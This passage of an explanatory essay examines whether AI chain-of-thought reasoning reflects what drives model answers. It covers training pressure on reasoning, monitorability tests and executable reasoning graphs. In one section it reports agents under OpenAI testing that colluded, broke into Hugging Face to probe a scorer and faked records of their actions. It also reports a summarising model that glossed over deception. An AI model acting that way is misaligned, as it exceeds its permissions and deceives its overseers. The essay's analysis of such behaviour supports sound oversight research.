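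Nobody can make a comparable measurement of an expert's judgement. Brain scanners mostly record the combined activity of very many cells, and training a probe on the engineer would require far more of her judgements than a panel collects. Researchers also can't return her to the moment before she opened the evidence file, suppress only her knowledge of the base rate, and see whether she still says 20%. In their variant of the lawyer's story, Bondy and Carter had to imagine brain scientists who could stop evidence from having any causal effect while leaving the lawyer's inference otherwise normal. Researchers can attempt a similar intervention on a model, but they can't yet do so on a person.

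## Reasoning records in training and in use

Measurements of a model's internals describe the model at one stage of training, and further training can change how its written reasoning relates to its answers. If developers reward a chain of thought for how it reads, the model may learn to write reasoning that satisfies readers. This pressure is weaker when they reward only the final answer.

### What the reward depends on

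In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a question, and a program or another model scores each one. Training then raises the probability of the attempts that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others.

Suppose a model answers a chemistry question twice, and both times chooses the correct answer, C, because a professor favoured it. One chain of thought mentions the professor and the other contains only chemistry. If the score depends on the answer alone, both attempts score the same and training favours neither chain. Suppose instead that a grader also reads the chains and adds 0.6 points for the first and 0.9 for the second, because the chemistry looks more rigorous. The first attempt is then 0.15 below the pair's average and the second is 0.15 above it, so training will make the model less likely to mention the professor,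 even if his opinion still decides the answer.

Rewarding only the answer doesn't make the written reasoning accurate, since the model can still use the professor's opinion without mentioning it. Some pressure to please may also remain. Developers reward replies that users like, and because the same network writes the reasoning, habits learned in the replies could spread to it.

As of September 2026, OpenAI's practice is to keep chains of thought away from automated graders during reinforcement learning, but it has not always managed this. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that graders had seen the reasoning in some of the training of its recent models. OpenAI was less worried about these particular accidents after examining its evidence, and the reviewer at Redwood, an AI safety research organisation,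 mostly agreed with its analysis. But OpenAI still expects that enough of this kind of training pressure would make reasoning less useful to the people or programs that monitor it for signs of misbehaviour.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* argues that reading a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only its actions and outputs. It also warns that this advantage could disappear as training methods or data change, or as models grow. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become less informative to monitors. OpenAI has added its monitoring test results to the published safety documents of several models, going back to o3, and released test data and code so that other developers can report comparable results.

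These tests set a lower standard than faithfulness, because the text only has to reveal enough for a monitor to raise an alarm. A chain of thought containing "I'll edit the test so that my program passes" meets that standard, even if the stated reason for wanting to pass is wrong.

### Rewarding accounts that match behaviour

Developers could try to reward explanations for being accurate rather than for looking good. For example, they could plant cues, as in the tests described earlier, and train the model to mention any cue that changed its answer.

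This could raise the acknowledgement rate without making the text more informative. Suppose that before training, a model mentions the professor in 25% of the answers his opinion changed and 5% of those it didn't. A mention is five times as likely when his opinion changed the answer. If the model mentions him in 95% of both after training, its acknowledgement rate has almost quadrupled, but readers can no longer tell from a mention whether his opinion changed the answer.

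A good test of such training would therefore include answers the cue didn't affect and kinds of influence absent from the training. Plunkett and colleagues' training did carry over to preferences it hadn't covered, but their models reported numbers instead of writing chains of thought.

Another way is to reward explanations that let a reader predict what the model does in altered cases. If the engineer writes "20%, because of the base rate", a reader would predict that she'd have said about 50% if half of comparable stations had opened late. Stock phrases score badly because they don't imply any particular answer. But an explanation can predict behaviour well and still misdescribe the process. The two engineers with identical weights took their steps in a different order, yet an account of how one worked would perfectly predict the other's estimates.

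Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat both faithful reasoning and accurate self-description as forms of self-consistency. They argue that developers usually train models on one question at a time, which can't reveal a mismatch between what a model does on some questions and how it describes itself on others. They propose adding a term to the usual training objective:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]$$

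Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how well the model does on ordinary training data, and $\phi$ scores a group of its responses for consistency, for example 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they aren't. The number $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts. The first term is needed because a model can easily be consistent without being useful, for example by answering C to every question and outputting "I always answer C" when asked about its behavior.

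Developers can make a model's descriptions of its behaviour more consistent with that behaviour by changing either one, and Pres and colleagues include both approaches. If the engineer relied on intuition but cited the base rate, she could rewrite her rationale to mention the intuition, or she could start using base rates. Either change would make her stated reasons match how she makes future estimates, but only the rewritten rationale would explain how she reached the original 20%.

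A third option is to remove the influence by training a model to give the same answer whatever opinion the user expresses, which leaves less for the model to report. That may be the best outcome for someone who wants unbiased answers, but it doesn't make the model better at reporting the influences that remain. Pres and colleagues also cite experiments in which such consistency training made models defer to users more.

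### Reasoning that a program can run

Researchers can make sure that the answer comes from the written reasoning, instead of checking whether it did. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) trained four small models (2 to 4 billion parameters) to write their reasoning as a graph. Each node is either a number from the question or an operation on earlier nodes. Ordinary software then carries out the operations and takes the value of the last node as the answer.

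An answer produced this way depends on the written steps, because the software has no other input. But the model still chooses the steps, and the graph doesn't show why it chose them. When Claude worked backwards from the user's answer of 4, it wrote that a cosine was 0.8 and multiplied by 5. If those steps were written as a graph, they would run correctly and give 4, but the graph wouldn't show where the 0.8 came from.

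To test whether the models relied on their graphs, Senatorov and colleagues ran a version in which the model wrote its own answer after the graph. They checked whether this answer matched the result of running the graph. Then they edited the graph, for example by replacing an operation, and checked whether the model's new answer matched the new result. The table gives the share of cases that passed both checks, averaged over the four models.

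| Questions | Shown two examples | Trained on example graphs | Then reinforcement learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Generated arithmetic problems (iGSM) | 2.1% | 44.0% | 48.2% |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 1.7% | 21.4% | 40.2% |
| Logic proofs (ProofWriter) | 28.8% | 49.4% | 52.4% |
| School maths with redefined symbols (GSM8k+) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The only large gain is the one from reinforcement learning on competition maths. On logic proofs, the models gained 3 points on average, with a spread of 22 between models. The reinforcement learning also directly rewarded one of the two things the score measures, because a model earned 3 reward points whenever its written answer matched its own graph. The combined score could therefore rise even if the models responded no better to edited graphs. The edited graphs are the more convincing half of the test because training did not directly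 reward how models responded to them.

The zeros in the last row are harder to explain. For these questions, the researchers changed the meaning of the four arithmetic symbols, so that "+" might mean "add the two numbers and subtract 2". Qwen3-4B's graphs gave the correct answer 44.29% of the time when the software ran them with the new meanings. Only 0.20% of the model's own written answers were correct, but 42.0% were correct for the original questions, which used ordinary arithmetic. Senatorov and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised the original answers and ignored its graph.

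The model may instead have used its graph but read the symbols with their ordinary meanings. The researchers had changed what the symbols meant but not the steps, so anyone who follows a correct graph using ordinary arithmetic will get the original answer. A model that did this would score about as well on the original questions as its graphs did on the altered ones, which is what happened. The researchers could distinguish between these explanations by checking whether the answers to edited graphs matched what ordinary arithmetic gives.

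Executable reasoning also has drawbacks. When the software supplied the answers, the graph method had the best average accuracy on four of the five sets of questions, but it reached only 19% on competition maths, compared with 61% for models trained by reinforcement learning to reason in ordinary prose. Senatorov and colleagues suggest that some of this gap comes from models having memorised solutions written in prose. They also accept that the method suits only problems that can be broken into explicit operations. For example, the engineer could write her base rate as a division, but she could not write her sense that the contractor is in trouble that way.

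### Inferring what agents wanted

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI first reported that the agents had done this to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In August, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood came to a different view in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

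The agents had to hack particular programs using only a weakness named in the instructions. The test's creators estimate that this was impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, which OpenAI had not intended. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The investigators had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and unedited chains of thought. They concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked rather than to steal answers. The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer as well as whether it was right, in which case a correct answer would be worthless without a convincing story about where it came from.

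For part of the evidence, an AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tagged every motive it found in their reasoning.

| Apparent motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---:|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
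| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts alone can't answer the question, because at least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the first two tags. When the system had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Even these two motives overlap, since an agent might want the record of an earlier attempt either to copy its solution or to see how the scorer had graded it. The agent that became a leading coordinator of the attack wrote about finding earlier records of its own task and about helping the wider group.

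The agents' behaviour is better evidence. Within hours of starting their message board, they could produce the correct answer to any of their tasks, more than two days before most of them joined the attack. Some then warned newcomers not to look at the answers, because they thought the scorer would disqualify anyone who had seen them. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most activity on the board was about getting the scorer to accept their results. Cotra also said, in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), that the agents kept coordinating after they had the answers and turned to the scoring system. Agents trying only to get the answers would have had little reason to do any of this.

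OpenAI had not set up the check that the agents feared, but a false belief can motivate an action as well as a true one, so this doesn't count against the inference. In a discussion titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that the test's public code does include such a check, so the agents' belief may have been sensible, though wrong.

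It is less clear whether the agents wanted to help one another. Many shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail. But those who agreed often believed they had already lost their chance of passing (one wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero"), so their agreement is weak evidence of altruism. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations. Talk of helping "peers" might therefore describe a trained habit, as people find reasons for their own habits.

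By contrast, the agents' stated ethical concerns seldom predicted what they did. In a sample of transcripts, agents often acknowledged that they were doing something unintended, but such concerns rarely limited their actions. One agent did refuse to take part because the activity was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data. But one noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, which might have led a reader to expect it to stop, and then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

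### How far the evidence supports the motive

The agents don't seem to have written their reasoning for the scorer, which is one reason to take it seriously. At least 20% showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, but the investigators found no evidence of agents planning to disguise their chains of thought. They aren't sure why, but one possibility they raise is that the agents didn't care who might read their chains of thought because OpenAI doesn't train on them. The search could also have missed such planning, since an agent that disguised its reasoning might avoid writing down that it was doing so.

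The record of the agents' behaviour was also imperfect, because about 7% of the transcripts contained actions or results that agents had successfully faked. The investigators found only fakes that were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

Wijk and colleagues call their answers preliminary, describe motives as "apparent", and say they had no time to inspect the motive tags in detail. They are also less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

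An experiment would provide stronger evidence about motive. If the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer, agents told that the scorer checks only the final answer should be much less likely to attack the site. The investigators could not test this on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. For that model, they could only compare what the agents wrote with what the agents did.

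Readers on LessWrong also objected that OpenAI had limited the investigation to seven questions and a short period, and could redact the findings. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. OpenAI let them publish only thirty passages of the agents' original reasoning, so they paraphrased others. Outsiders can't fully check how the investigators interpreted the transcripts as a result.

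### Summaries of reasoning

The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read in six days, so they relied heavily on summaries by GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents involved were copies of that model. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given a harmful change an innocent-sounding description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Another analysis described differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. These examples do not establish an error rate, but they show that a summary can misrepresent reasoning even when the original states it openly.

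Ordinary users often see only a summary of a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *o1 System Card*, which describes the company's first reasoning models, reports that ChatGPT showed users a summarised version of the chain of thought. Summarising adds a second step at which the mention of an influence can be lost. If the chain of thought mentioned a decisive hint 80% of the time and the summary kept 70% of those mentions, users would learn of the hint in only 56% of cases. In the other cases, they couldn't tell whether the hint was missing from the chain of thought or only from the summary.

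A summary of a model's chain of thought is written for a reader, so a developer has more reason to reward the summary than the chain of thought for being clear and pleasant to read. Rewarding the summary need not affect the chain of thought if the developer trains the two separately. But a user who likes the summary has learned little about whether the chain of thought was faithful.

### Rationales drafted with a language model

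An expert can now ask a chatbot to write her rationale. Suppose the engineer settles on 20% by feel, types in the figure and a description of the pumping station, and asks for a paragraph justifying it. The chatbot's only information about how she reached 20% is what she tells it. It may find a good comparison group and explain the base rate better than she could, and she may sincerely agree with every sentence. She would then have a good argument for her belief, but the argument would have played no part in producing it, as with the lawyer who found a sound argument after consulting the cards.

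If many experts did this, rationales would become weaker evidence of how they reached their figures. In the earlier example, the probability that an expert had used a base rate rose from 50% to 60% when the rationale cited one. If chatbots led 95% of experts to cite a base rate, whether or not they had used one, the probability would stay at 50%. Good writing would also become weaker evidence of an expert's knowledge, because someone who knew little about pumping stations could submit the same paragraph.

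A draft can change a figure as well as justify it. If the engineer reads the draft before her final estimate and finds a risk she had overlooked, she may revise her number. The draft would then be one of the causes of her new estimate, and the panel would benefit from the point whoever thought of it. But if four of her colleagues also consult the same chatbot, the panel may count evidence from one source as if it came from five independent ones.

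Organisers could ask experts to keep their conversations with the chatbot. If the engineer's first message was "Give me reasons for 20%", the panel would know that she had the number before the chatbot supplied any reasons. If she began by asking how often comparable stations open late and gave a figure only after seeing the answer, the panel would have some evidence that the base rate came first, but she could still have had 20% in mind before she typed anything.
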